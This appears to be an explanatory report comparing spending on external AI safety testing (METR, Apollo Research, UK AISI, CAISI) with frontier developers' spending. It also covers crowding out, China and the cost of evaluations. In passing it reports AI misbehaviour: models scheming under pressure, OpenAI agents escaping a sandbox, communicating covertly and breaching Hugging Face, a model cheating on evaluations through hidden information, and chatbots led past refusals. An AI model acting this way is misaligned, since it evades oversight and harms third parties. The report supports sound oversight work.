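# Spending on external AI safety testing compared with AI development, and whether competition crowds out safety work

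## Who tests frontier AI models from outside, and what the comparison measures

External AI testing is the evaluation of an AI model, or of its developer's safety practices, by people the developer does not employ. Most of it concerns frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The outside testers are small compared with the leading developers, which employ thousands of people. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a prominent nonprofit in the field, had 20 employees in March 2024, according to TIME's *Nobody Knows How to Safety-Test AI*. It had fewer than 50 full-time staff in October 2026, according to CNBC's check of its website.

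A few dozen people at a nonprofit examine models built by companies with thousands of staff. How large is the gap in resources on a like-for-like basis, and does competition among developers widen it by crowding out safety work?

Headcounts are a crude first comparison. A developer's thousands of employees include people who sell subscriptions and run offices, and METR is one of several testers. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Andrew Freedman, who runs Fathom, a nonprofit that campaigns for government-licensed AI auditors, estimates that the field has a few dozen organisations worldwide. Counting all these organisations would narrow the gap somewhat, but it would also combine groups that do quite different jobs.

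### The testers and what they test for

In a typical evaluation, a tester gives an AI system a series of questions or scenarios and analyses the responses. Some evaluations measure what the system can do, for instance in hacking or biology. Others test for bad behaviour, such as lying or taking actions that nobody assigned. A tester may also examine the company's safety procedures rather than the model itself.

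METR focuses on AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on a computer with little human direction. METR says it has historically measured what agents can do, from small code edits to fully autonomous AI research. More recently, it has also studied whether agents might take actions that no human intended, and whether anyone could detect and contain them.

Apollo Research works on scheming, which its *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) defines as AI models covertly subverting their developers in pursuit of unintended goals. In December 2024 it published tests of six frontier models and found that several could scheme when the testers strongly nudged them to pursue a goal. This finding does not show how often a model would scheme in ordinary use. In July 2026 the group assessed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for strategic deception, scheming and sabotage.

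SecureBio, another nonprofit, tests whether models have biological knowledge that could help someone cause an outbreak. OpenAI has used one of SecureBio's tests, the Virology Capabilities Test, as an outside benchmark. Transluce, a research nonprofit, has a broader focus. CNBC groups it with METR and Apollo Research as organisations that assess models' capabilities and risks and flag bad behaviour.

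Commercial firms do some of the same work. In 2025, the security company Irregular assessed OpenAI's GPT-5 in a round of outside testing that included offensive cybersecurity. Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consulting firm Accenture, tests Anthropic's safeguards and whether Anthropic's models behave in line with human values. Vals AI, which grew from eight employees to roughly 30 during 2026, builds benchmarks of how well models perform industry-specific tasks. This is external testing, but much of it measures how useful a model is to a business, so including Vals AI's staff or funding in a total for safety testing overstates that total.

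Two government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), also test models for dangerous properties before release. CAISI, which is part of the Commerce Department, focuses on capabilities relevant to national security. According to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*, CAISI had agreements with five developers by mid-2026: new ones with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and renegotiated versions of 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. It has also published an evaluation of a model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek.

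The EU AI Office is primarily a regulator, though it also does testing. Founders Pledge, a charity that advises donors, described it as the first body due to hold binding enforcement powers over frontier AI, from 2 August 2026. The office relies for some of its technical methods on the same small pool of specialists as other testers. METR, for example, has a contract to help the office assess the risk that humans lose control of AI systems.

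### Access by permission

Outsiders can test a product that is already on sale without the developer's consent. The US Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, covertly tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok in 2026. According to Tom's Guide's *US senator readies AI safety hearings*, each chatbot first refused and then, within 12 hours of testing, produced information that could help someone plan a terrorist attack. OpenAI replied that the testers had used an older version of ChatGPT and that its safeguards had improved since. The weakness of testing without consent is that it comes late, after the product's release.

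Pre-deployment evaluation, the testing of a model before its public release, requires the developer to give outside testers access. METR labels 19 of the 22 evaluations and risk assessments it lists up to September 2026 as partnerships. The other three, done without company involvement, all concern models from the DeepSeek and Qwen families, which their Chinese developers publish for anyone to download.

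For most of the field's short history, developers have given this access voluntarily. "As a result, you have to stay on their good side," the former METR researcher Lawrence Chan told Axios in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*. Chan traces several of the testers' complaints, among them short testing windows and tight limits on how much they may use a model, back to this one fact. (A testing window is the time between a tester's first access to a model and the model's release.)

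Law and official policy have only slightly changed outside testing. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, several developers pledged to support outside evaluation, but they have no legal duty to do so. According to NPR, the EU's AI Act recommends outside evaluators without requiring them. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) points to scenarios in which the Act's Code of Practice requires an independent assessment, but developers choose whether to sign the code. In the United States, President Trump signed an order on 2 June 2026 that directs the government to evaluate frontier models' cyber capabilities before release, with up to 30 days of early access for its agencies. California followed in September with two laws, one of which creates a state registry of AI auditors.

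An accident moved external testing to the centre of policy. In July 2026, according to Business Standard, hundreds of OpenAI's agents escaped an isolated test environment, found an unauthorised way to communicate with one another and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers store and share AI models, datasets and code. OpenAI then brought in METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how humans might lose control of AI, to investigate.

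Two employees and a contractor carried out METR's side of that investigation. Liu (2026) writes in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* that the breach "loomed large" over a Senate hearing on 30 September. Krishnan (2026) reports in *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident* that METR's president, Chris Painter, asked government and companies at the hearing to tell the public more about capabilities, safeguards and incidents. The day before the hearing, six technology companies had signed a voluntary accord at the White House that included a pledge to work with an independent auditor or evaluator.

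Anthropic and OpenAI also promised to admit embedded evaluators, outside testers who work inside a developer with access close to an employee's. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reported that six METR staff received such access in October 2026. OpenAI announced a programme with four organisations in November, but several researchers consider the terms narrower than its chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

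The breach also changed what outside testers want to examine. OpenAI's agents did their damage during pre-release testing, so a check just before release would have come too late. METR had argued in January 2025, in a note listed in its *Updates*, that models can be dangerous before public deployment. After the breach, Marius Hobbhahn, who heads Apollo Research, argued similarly for testing during training. If they are right, external testing has to cover internal deployment (a developer's use of a model inside the company) as well as launches, and a budget sized only for launches is too small.

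### External testing, internal testing and safety research

Developers run far more tests than outsiders do. Kumari notes in *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* that much of the testing still happens inside the companies. OpenAI combines automated tests with expert reviews under its Preparedness Framework, its policy for tracking dangerous capabilities. Google DeepMind uses automated assessments and red-teaming, in which specialists try to get around a model's safeguards.

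Safety research differs from both kinds of testing, which examine what a particular model does. Safety researchers look for methods to make models behave as their developers intend, or to reveal when they do not. Their work includes training techniques, monitoring systems and the study of a model's internal workings.

Real projects don't fit neatly into these categories. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes three forms of outside assessment. Only one is an independent evaluation, in which outsiders apply their own methods. In another, subject experts try out a model and fill in surveys that feed into OpenAI's assessment. In the third, outsiders review OpenAI's methods. For example, before releasing its gpt-oss models, which anyone can download and modify, OpenAI retrained them to see how dangerous a malicious user could make them. Outsiders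 reviewed the procedure and the results but did not repeat the experiment, because few organisations beyond the major developers have the infrastructure to run it. The reviewers changed the final procedure, but OpenAI produced the evidence and bore most of the cost.

Goodfire, one of the four organisations in OpenAI's November programme, is harder to classify. Its researchers will analyse the internals of OpenAI's models, and the findings will be read mainly by OpenAI's own researchers, who will use them to make improvements. Mowshowitz (2026) remarks in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that this looks a lot like contract work. Goodfire is external to OpenAI, but the purpose of its work is closer to safety research. METR's accounts are similarly ambiguous, since it develops general measurement methods as well as assessing particular models.

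Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, but "safety" here could cover Faculty's evaluators, in-house testing, research or some mixture. The article also repeats a claim from the film *The AI Doc* that more than 20,000 people work on artificial general intelligence (AI that matches humans across most tasks) and fewer than 200 on AI safety, without saying whose jobs count. METR's staff alone could make up nearly a quarter of those 200. Presumably the film-makers used a narrow definition of safety work or an old count. Either way, the hundred-to-one ratio is a poor guide to how developers divide their own staff.

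Testers' accounts can mislead in two further ways. METR takes no payment from AI companies but uses a significant amount of free model access from them, so its budget omits part of the real cost of its testing. The roughly $71 million it announced in August 2026 is money that donors have promised, and METR has not yet spent all of it.

### Three senses of crowding out

People who say that competition crowds out safety work may mean that the amount of safety work falls, that it grows more slowly than everything else and loses share, or that competition draws away the staff, computing or time it needs, regardless of its budget.

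A hypothetical developer shows how these measures can diverge. It starts with 90 units of capability spending (what it spends to make its models more able) and 10 units of safety spending, so its safety share, the part of the combined budget that goes to safety work, is 10%. It gives testers four weeks with each new model. Each of the other rows describes a different possible next year for the developer.

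| | Capability spending | Safety spending | Safety share | Testing window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting year | 90 | 10 | 10% | 4 weeks |
| Amount falls | 60 | 8 | 11.8% | 4 weeks |
| Share falls | 360 | 20 | 5.3% | 4 weeks |
| Time drawn away | 90 | 10 | 10% | 1 week |

If a developer loses customers to a rival and cuts every budget, but cuts safety by a smaller percentage than the rest, safety spending falls while its share of the total rises. If the safety budget instead doubles while capability spending quadruples, the developer can truthfully announce that it has doubled safety spending, and a critic can truthfully reply that safety's share has almost halved. Which measure matters more depends on whether making models safe takes more work as they become more capable.

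The last row is the easiest to miss because the budget doesn't change. The developer launches earlier than planned to beat a competitor, which leaves its testers one week instead of four. The budget also wouldn't change if the developer moved its experienced safety researchers to product work and replaced them with novices on the same pay.

METR's chief executive, Beth Barnes, told Business Insider that the organisation was struggling to hire researchers and that the obstacle was talent rather than money. Developers may be outbidding METR for the same people, which would be a form of crowding out, but her comments are equally consistent with very few people having the necessary skills.

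Safety's share of spending could also fall at a developer with no rivals, because training larger models takes far more computing while testing them does not. Showing that competition crowded out safety work would require comparing the developer's budget with what it would have been under less competitive pressure, which nobody observes.

External testing complicates matters further because most of its funding does not come from developers' safety budgets. Donors can double METR's income in the same year that a developer trims its own safety team. Competition can still affect outside testers, but mainly through how early developers give them access, how much of the model developers let them use, and who is left for them to hire.

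## How much is spent on outside testing and how much on AI development

Donors promised METR about $71 million in the six months to August 2026. If METR spent all of it in one year, that would be about 0.18% of Anthropic's annual spending on computing and infrastructure, based on its third-quarter rate. METR will probably spread the money over several years, which would make the share smaller. But Anthropic's spending also includes the cost of running its models for paying customers, so the share would be larger if only development were counted.

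### What the testers have

The amount pledged to an organization can differ a good deal from its income in a given year. In October 2024, the Audacious Project, a philanthropic funding initiative housed at the nonprofit TED, raised about $17 million for METR's work, according to METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project*. Yet METR's contributions from all donors in 2024 came to $13.6 million, according to the tax filing that CNBC cites, so at least $3.4 million of the grant must have arrived in another year. The $71 million will presumably also be spread over more than one year, and not all of it will pay for testing models. METR also plans to use it to investigate incidents, evaluate developers' monitoring systems and track how far AI is speeding up its own development.

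FAR.AI, a nonprofit that researches AI safety and looks for weaknesses in models, secured over $30 million in commitments during 2025, according to *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026). This funding is harder to classify because testing is only part of what FAR.AI plans to do. It plans to grow from 15 researchers to more than 30, start a technical policy team, train at least 20 fellows a year and run more workshops.

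Grants for specific tests are much smaller. Founders Pledge's *Our Frontier AI Grantmaking in the First Half of 2026* (2026) lists $500,000 for FAR.AI to develop tests of whether models manipulate people, which the EU AI Office needs for its enforcement work. Apart Research received $200,000 for six months of work on the same subject, and the EvalEval Coalition received $63,000 for a public dashboard of comparable test results. The three grants total $763,000, which Anthropic spends on computing and infrastructure about every ten minutes at its third-quarter rate.

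Epoch AI, a nonprofit that benchmarks models and tracks the industry's finances, is also a kind of outside evaluator. Coefficient Giving, a large philanthropic funder, gave it $22.7 million in general support in October 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Support us*. Much of Epoch AI's work is research on AI trends, including many of the developer figures below, so most of this grant probably doesn't belong in a total for safety testing. The $40 million that Vals AI raised in August 2026 is investment in a for-profit startup rather than a grant, and the investors presumably expect a return.

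This count is too low because it leaves out Apollo Research and Transluce. CNBC gave figures for METR and Vals AI but not for those two, and an estimate based on their headcounts would be unreliable.

The usual comparison of government spending on AI testing needs correcting, even though governments publish their budgets. Mint described the UK AI Security Institute as the world's best-funded agency for testing cutting-edge models, with £240 million received in 2025 and an annual budget of about £66 million. Mint put the equivalent US agency's budget at $10 million a year.

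In its research plans, the UK Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT, 2025), which funds the institute, allocated it £66 million for the financial year 2025/26 and £60 million for each of the following four years. The institute's current annual budget is therefore £60 million. The £240 million is the total for the four later years, which DSIT's *£55 billion R&D funding boost to unlock UK breakthroughs* confirms as the allocation for the spending review period.

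This is a cut of 9%, followed by a freeze until 2030. Inflation will further reduce the value of the frozen sum, while DSIT's overall research budget is due to grow in real terms. DSIT explains in a footnote that the money reflects planned activity "to maintain current operations". It also warns that it may move money between years and programmes, so the later figures could change.

The American figure is uncertain. Congress directed at least $55 million to AI research and measurement at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the agency that houses CAISI. Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations* (2026) quotes CAISI's part as "up to $10,000,000" to expand NIST's AI efforts through the centre. This wording sets a maximum for that part, but seems to allow CAISI to draw on the rest of the $55 million as well. *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026), sent to the leading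 members of the House appropriations committee in April 2026, describes the $10 million simply as "allocated" to CAISI and requests full funding of NIST's AI work for the following year.

If CAISI has $10 million a year and a pound is worth $1.33, the UK institute has about eight times as much money. Both bodies do research as well as testing, and CAISI also works on standards. CAISI has agreements with five developers, so even if it spent everything on testing their models, it would have $2 million a year for each developer.

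| Organisation | Amount | Kind of money | Date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR | $13.6 million | Contributions (a year's income) | 2024 | CNBC |
| METR | About $71 million | Commitments | Six months to August 2026 | CNBC |
| UK AI Security Institute | £66 million | Annual budget | 2025/26 | DSIT |
| UK AI Security Institute | £60 million a year | Planned annual budget | 2026/27 to 2029/30 | DSIT |
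| CAISI | Up to $10 million | Annual budget | Fiscal year 2026 | Federal Budget IQ |
| FAR.AI | Over $30 million | Commitments | 2025 | *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* |
| Epoch AI | $22.7 million | Commitment (grant for general support) | October 2026 | Epoch AI |
| Vals AI | $40 million | Investment round | August 2026 | CNBC |

These entries are income, plans and promises, not records of spending, so any ratio based on them compares what testers might spend with what developers have mostly already spent.

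### What the developers spend

The best figures for Anthropic come from the prospectus it prepared before selling shares to the public. Reuters' *Anthropic's IPO filings* (2026) reported that the company spent $7.33 billion on computing and infrastructure in 2025, three times as much as in 2024 and more than half of its $12.65 billion in operating expenses. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books* (2026) reported that this spending reached $8.95 billion in the first half of 2026, up from $2.33 billion a year earlier. In the third quarter, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion, more than in the previous two quarters together, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*.

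The annualised $40 billion is that quarter's cost multiplied by four. Anthropic has not paid that much in any year. If the fourth quarter costs the same as the third, the bill for calendar 2026 will be about $29 billion.

The bill combines the computing Anthropic uses to develop models with the computing it uses to run Claude for customers, which this comparison would ideally separate. Epoch AI's *Company spending breakdown* separates the two for 2025, but it relies on projections The Information reported that December, and it cannot separate out what Anthropic pays its staff.

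OpenAI's accounts give a closer measure of capability spending. *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion* (Zitron, 2026) reports figures from audited documents that Zitron says the Financial Times independently verified. Of the $34 billion OpenAI spent in 2025, $19.18 billion went to research and development, up from $7.81 billion in 2024, according to Jacobs's *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it*. More than half of the research money, $10.59 billion, went to Microsoft, presumably for computing. Another $7.5 billion was cost of revenue, which Jacobs takes to be mostly the cost of running models for users. Sales and marketing took $5.73 billion, about 80 times the total donors promised METR in its 2026 round.

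OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on computing in 2026, triple the 2025 amount, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* describes the same sum as a commitment, so it belongs in the table as planned spending.

Capital expenditure, the money companies put into lasting assets such as data centres and chips, is larger still. In April, Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) put AI capital expenditure by the companies that run the biggest cloud data centres at nearly $700 billion for the year. After first-quarter results, Tom's Hardware reported about $725 billion of planned spending by Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta, up 77% from $410 billion in 2025.

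| Company | Amount | What it covers | Date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | $7.33 billion | Computing and infrastructure | 2025 | Reuters |
| Anthropic | $12.65 billion | All operating expenses | 2025 | Reuters |
| Anthropic | $8.95 billion | Computing and infrastructure | First half of 2026 | Hindustan Times |
| Anthropic | Nearly $10 billion | Computing and infrastructure | Third quarter of 2026 | Epoch AI |
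| OpenAI | $7.81 billion | Research and development | 2024 | Jacobs |
| OpenAI | $19.18 billion | Research and development | 2025 | Jacobs |
| OpenAI | About $34 billion | All spending | 2025 | Zitron |
| OpenAI | About $50 billion | Computing (planned) | 2026 | Epoch AI |
| Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta | About $725 billion | Capital expenditure (planned) | 2026 | Tom's Hardware |

### The ratio, and what to divide by

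METR's $71 million is 0.18% of Anthropic's annualised $40 billion and 0.01% of $725 billion in capital expenditure. The eighteenfold difference comes entirely from the denominator, so anyone who quotes such a percentage needs to say what question they are using it to answer.

A developer's computing bill is a reasonable denominator for comparing a tester's resources with the cost of building and running the models it examines. But one developer's bill is too small, because METR examined OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 as well as Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 in September. Adding OpenAI's planned $50 billion brings the total to about $90 billion and lowers the ratio from 0.18% to 0.08%. Using Anthropic's bill alone, but taking its probable total for calendar 2026 instead of the annualised rate, raises the ratio from 0.18% to 0.24%.

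Research and development spending is the better denominator for comparing testing with the effort to make models more capable. The cleanest comparison is for 2024, because both figures are totals for that year rather than pledges. METR took in $13.6 million and OpenAI spent $7.81 billion on research and development, a ratio of 0.17%. The similar 0.18% for Anthropic is a coincidence, since it is for a different developer in a different year. Even OpenAI's research budget isn't purely capability spending, because it presumably covers safety researchers too.

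Capital expenditure can be used to compare spending on checking AI with the whole industry's investment in AI infrastructure, but it is a misleading measure of frontier development. Axios notes that some of the money goes to future data centre leases, power contracts and the upkeep of existing systems. Much of the computing capacity it buys serves ordinary cloud customers and the technology companies' own products, and according to the title of an Epoch AI article, frontier developers don't use most AI computing. Developers also rent computing from the same companies, so adding Anthropic's bill to Google's and Amazon's capital expenditure would count some of the same chips twice.

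A typical one-gigawatt AI data centre costs $38 billion to build and equip, according to Epoch AI. METR's entire $71 million funding round would pay for about a five-hundredth of that.

The $71 million promised to METR is a multi-year commitment, so it is fairer to compare it with Anthropic's other multi-year commitments than with money Anthropic has already spent. Between the end of 2025 and its October 2026 filing, Anthropic committed $417 billion to computing and infrastructure under agreements lasting from one to 20 years, according to Hindustan Times. METR's $71 million is 0.017% of that. Totals for Anthropic's obligations vary with what they include. Reuters reported $518 billion from an earlier draft of the prospectus, and Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, arrives at roughly $800 billion, which would lower the ratio to about 0.01%.

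The latest figures for all the testers in the table, not just METR, add up to about $254 million, counting every promise and investment round as though the recipient would spend it within a year. This is 0.28% of the $90 billion that Anthropic and OpenAI are together spending on computing at current rates and plans. For the true total to reach 1%, the table would have to be missing about $650 million a year. The table does leave out Apollo Research, Transluce, SecureBio and the commercial security firms, but it is hard to believe they add up to anything like that, since METR is one of the field's better-known organisations and had $13.6 million in 2024.

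An estimate in the newsletter ChinaTalk puts all Western philanthropy for AI safety, including research as well as testing, at $250 million to $600 million a year. Even the top of that range is 0.67% of the same $90 billion. This is one writer's estimate and the range is wide, but it supports the conclusion that spending on outside testing is well under 1% of that sum, and perhaps a tenth of 1% for a single leading tester.

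The gap in money is larger than the gap in people. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees at the end of September 2026, according to Mowshowitz, and METR had fewer than 50, a ratio of a little over 100 to one. Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure, $40 billion a year at its third-quarter rate, is more than 500 times METR's $71 million funding round. The difference is mostly the cost of chips. Anthropic spends about $7.5 million a year per employee on computing and infrastructure, while METR would have about $1.4 million per person for everything, including salaries, even if it spent the whole round in one year.

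### How the figures mislead

These figures make testers look richer than they are, mainly because METR's $71 million was promised over several years. If METR spreads it evenly over three years, it will spend about $24 million a year, and the ratio to Anthropic's bill drops from 0.18% to 0.06%. The $254 million total is also inflated by commercial investment, with Vals AI's round alone making up 16% of the total, and by FAR.AI's fellowships and Epoch AI's economic research.

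Adding up testers' budgets may also count some money twice, because METR thanks the UK AI Security Institute as a donor on its website. This probably doesn't change the total much, but it is a reason to treat the total as only a rough upper limit on spending by the organisations it covers.

By contrast, the cash budget understates METR's resources because it leaves out free model access. If that access were worth as much as the entire $71 million, the ratio to Anthropic's computing bill would double to 0.36%. For the ratio to reach 2%, the access would have to be worth ten times as much as the cash. That seems unlikely for a staff of fewer than 50, though computing is the one input an evaluation can use in huge quantities without hiring anyone.

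The most serious omission is developers' own safety work. The cost of their testers and safety researchers is included in the denominator but not the numerator, so a ratio of 0.18% does not mean that 0.18% of AI spending goes to safety. Estimating the share that developers spend on safety requires separate evidence. The tables also exclude the $1 billion or more that Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest in AI safety over five years. Spread evenly, that would be at least $200 million a year from each company, nearly three times METR's whole funding round.

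### Whether the gap is widening

According to Epoch AI, Anthropic's spending on computing is growing about fourfold a year, from $433 million in 2023, and OpenAI's is growing about threefold. OpenAI's research and development costs grew by a factor of about 2.5 between 2024 and 2025.

To keep pace with Anthropic, METR's annual contributions would have needed to grow sixteenfold, from $13.6 million in 2024 to about $218 million in 2026. Keeping pace with OpenAI would have required ninefold growth, to about $122 million. METR raised commitments of $71 million, which is 5.2 times its 2024 contributions even if all of the money counts towards a single year.

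The ratio has fallen as a result. Anthropic's computing bill for 2024 was about $2.4 billion, a third of the 2025 figure, so contributions to METR that year equalled about 0.56% of it. The highest comparable figure for 2026 is 0.24%, based on Anthropic's probable bill for the calendar year. METR's funding grew very fast for a nonprofit, but it still shrank by more than half relative to Anthropic's computing bill in two years.

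METR raised $71 million in six months. At that pace, it would raise $142 million a year, enough to match OpenAI's growth since 2024 though not Anthropic's. But fundraising is uneven, and nothing yet suggests that METR will raise the same amount every six months.

The change is larger for the UK institute because its budget has fallen. Its 2025/26 budget of £66 million (about $88 million) equalled 1.2% of Anthropic's computing bill for 2025. Its 2026/27 budget of £60 million (about $80 million) equals 0.2% of Anthropic's computing bill at the latest annualised rate. The ratio has fallen sixfold in roughly a year, and with the budget frozen until 2030, it will keep falling while Anthropic's spending grows. CAISI's record is too short to show a trend.

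The gap between spending on outside testing and on AI development is widening when development is measured by what the two leading developers spend, but it may not be when measured by the industry's spending on infrastructure. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that hyperscalers' capital spending quadrupled in the three years or so after OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, which is growth of about 1.6 times a year, or 2.5 times over two years. METR's spending will have grown faster than this if it spends its $71 million in one year, but will have grown only 1.7 times, and fallen behind, if it takes three.

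METR's income rose, but it fell relative to developers' spending, more because developers grew quickly than because METR lacked donors. The UK institute's budget fell both in amount and relative to developers' spending, but a government spending review set that budget, and there is no sign that competition between developers contributed to the fall. The ratio of testing funds to developers' spending matters less if a good evaluation costs about the same regardless of how much the developer spent on the model, and more if larger models and longer tasks make testing more expensive.

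Andrew Freedman of Fathom told CNBC he expects an "influx of capital" into the field. ChinaTalk predicts that Western AI safety philanthropy will pass $1 billion in 2027, after Anthropic and OpenAI sell shares to the public and make potential donors rich. Philanthropy would have to grow at least 1.7 to four times in a year from the present range of $250 million to $600 million, which could bring its growth close to that of the developers' spending. The prediction depends on those share sales, and OpenAI has already postponed its own until 2027.

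### China

Spending on outside testing in China is close to zero. Independent AI safety work there "has basically no money", according to a ChinaTalk writer who lived in Beijing and argues that the main obstacle is lack of funding rather than indifference to the risks. Graduates who care about the subject can choose between an underfunded doctoral track and a handful of jobs, and most are expected to find other work.

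China had 539 billionaires, together worth $2.2 trillion, according to the Forbes count that ChinaTalk cites. The difficulty is how Chinese law and custom direct their giving. The Charity Law of 2016 requires charities to register, disclose their finances and accept government supervision, and places charitable work under Communist Party leadership. Donors mostly stick to causes the state already approves of. In 2023, health received 37% of donations and education 25%, while all scientific research received around 10%.

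Chinese charities also received far less money than American ones in 2023, roughly $21 billion against $557 billion. Companies gave 77% of the Chinese total but only 7% of the American total, 67% of which came from individuals. American AI safety groups have depended heavily on a few wealthy people and foundations whose interests were unusual when they started giving. Such donors are much less likely to emerge in China's system, which relies on corporate donations to approved causes.

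Foreign donors can't easily fill the gap. Another law from 2016 requires overseas nonprofits to register an office in China or work through an approved Chinese partner, under the oversight of the public security authorities. Shawn Shieh, a researcher cited by ChinaTalk, found that within a few years many Chinese nonprofits went from getting 80–90% of their funding from abroad to getting 80–90% from domestic sources. An American foundation wanting to fund a Chinese equivalent of METR would therefore need official consent, and ChinaTalk doubts that Beijing would allow such funding on a large scale.

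China's largest institutions working on AI safety, such as the Shanghai AI Lab and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, are owned or backed by the government, and none has safety as its main purpose. The Shanghai lab has a dedicated safety programme and accounts for roughly one in ten papers in Concordia's database of Chinese frontier-safety research. It also builds the InternLM family of models. Safety competes for money with everything else these institutions do, so their total budgets are a poor guide to what they spend on testing.

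China's counterpart to the British and American institutes, CnAISDA, launched in February 2025. It is a network of people already employed at Tsinghua University and several state-backed bodies, with no budget or staff of its own, so there is no Chinese figure to compare with the £60 million and the $10 million. Some companies sell safety services, so safety work does exist in China, but it has almost no independent funding.

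China's six leading AI firms are also smaller, with about 10% of the combined AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic according to Epoch AI, so they presumably have less to spend on development. The ratio of outside testing to development spending would still be far lower than in the United States, because China has almost no philanthropic funding for outside testing. Foreign organizations such as METR and CAISI therefore do some of the published testing of Chinese models, with American and British funding.

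## What an outside evaluation costs in tasks, computing, staff and access

More capable models generally cost more to test. A model that can complete longer tasks needs longer tests, which take more time to build, more hours from the human experts it is compared against, and more computing to run. Testers also need skilled staff and the developer's permission, which money can only partly secure.

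### From first access to published report

METR has documented each stage of an evaluation across more than one project. Its report on the Hugging Face breach includes an account, with dates, of its dealings with a developer, and its research on time horizons describes how it builds and runs tests. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human takes, that the model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%.

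An evaluation that needs a developer's private models or records starts with agreeing terms. METR and OpenAI agreed theirs on 29 July 2026, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). The investigators would answer seven questions, including which models took part in the attack, how they reasoned and whether they hid their actions. The terms excluded OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach and the quality of OpenAI's own investigation. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report except an outline of the terms.

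A test of what a model can do also needs tasks. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) used 170, which take people anywhere from a second to 30 hours. In one eight-hour task, the agent has to take a program that tests trading strategies and make it run 30 times faster without breaking it. Each task needs clear instructions, a working computer environment and automatic scoring. METR revised the collection within a year, in January 2026. It removed 15 of the original tasks and changed 53, about 40% in total, and added 73 new ones. Most of the removals and changes dealt with confusing instructions, scoring errors or shortcuts that let an agent score without doing the work.

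The tester then has to find out how long the tasks take people. METR used more than 800 timed attempts, totalling 2,529 hours, by professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity with about five years' experience on average. Only successful attempts count towards a task's human time. On the two harder groups of tasks, 286 of 558 attempts succeeded, so METR needed almost two attempts for each usable measurement. Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, reports that METR pays the professionals at least $50 an hour. At $50 an hour, the 2,529 hours would cost about $126,000.

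Models are inconsistent, so Kwa and colleagues ran each one about eight times on every task, or roughly 1,360 runs per model. They then fitted a curve to each model's results:

p = σ(β × (log h − log t))

Here p is the model's chance of completing a task, t is the time the task takes a human, h is the model's time horizon, and β sets how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. The function σ turns any number into a probability and gives 50% at zero, so a model has a 50% chance on a task exactly as long as its time horizon. Estimating h requires some tasks that the model usually fails. METR had few of those left for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, and its estimate of that model's time horizon ranged from 5 to 66 hours.

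Someone has to read the transcripts, the records of what the model thought and did, because a model can get a high score by cheating. METR found that an unreleased OpenAI model repeatedly cheated on hard evaluations by getting at hidden information, according to Business Standard. An automatic scorer would count many such runs as successes. Reading transcripts also helps to explain failures. Kwa and colleagues reviewed 32 failed runs by OpenAI's o1 and found that the model had given up too early in half of them.

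Writing the report can take longer than the investigation. METR sent OpenAI six versions of its Hugging Face report between 1 and 21 August, and OpenAI replied with comments, corrections and redactions. The private version contained more than 100 verbatim excerpts from the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI allowed METR to publish only 30, so METR paraphrased others. OpenAI returned its final edits on 24 August, and METR published the report two days later. The process took four weeks, including six days that the investigators spent on OpenAI's premises.

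### A cost formula and an example

For one model attempting one task, the cost is roughly:

cost = task-building + (human hours × hourly wage × attempts) + (runs × computing per run) + analysts' time

The table below applies the formula to a one-hour task and a forty-hour task. It is illustrative, and METR has not published a comparable breakdown. The $50 wage and the eight runs come from METR's practice. Four human attempts should yield two usable times if half succeed. The computing price comes from *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026), which reports that the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a public comparison of AI agents, spent about $40,000 on 21,730 runs, or a little under $2 each. The example assumes that this price rises in proportion to task length. The staff hours are guesses, priced at $100 an hour.

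| Illustrative cost | One-hour task | Forty-hour task |
|---|---|---|
| Building the task (10 or 100 staff hours) | $1,000 | $10,000 |
| Timing humans (four attempts) | $200 | $8,000 |
| Computing (eight runs at $2 or $80) | $16 | $640 |
| Analysts' time (15 minutes or 3 hours per run) | $200 | $2,400 |
| Total | $1,416 | $21,040 |

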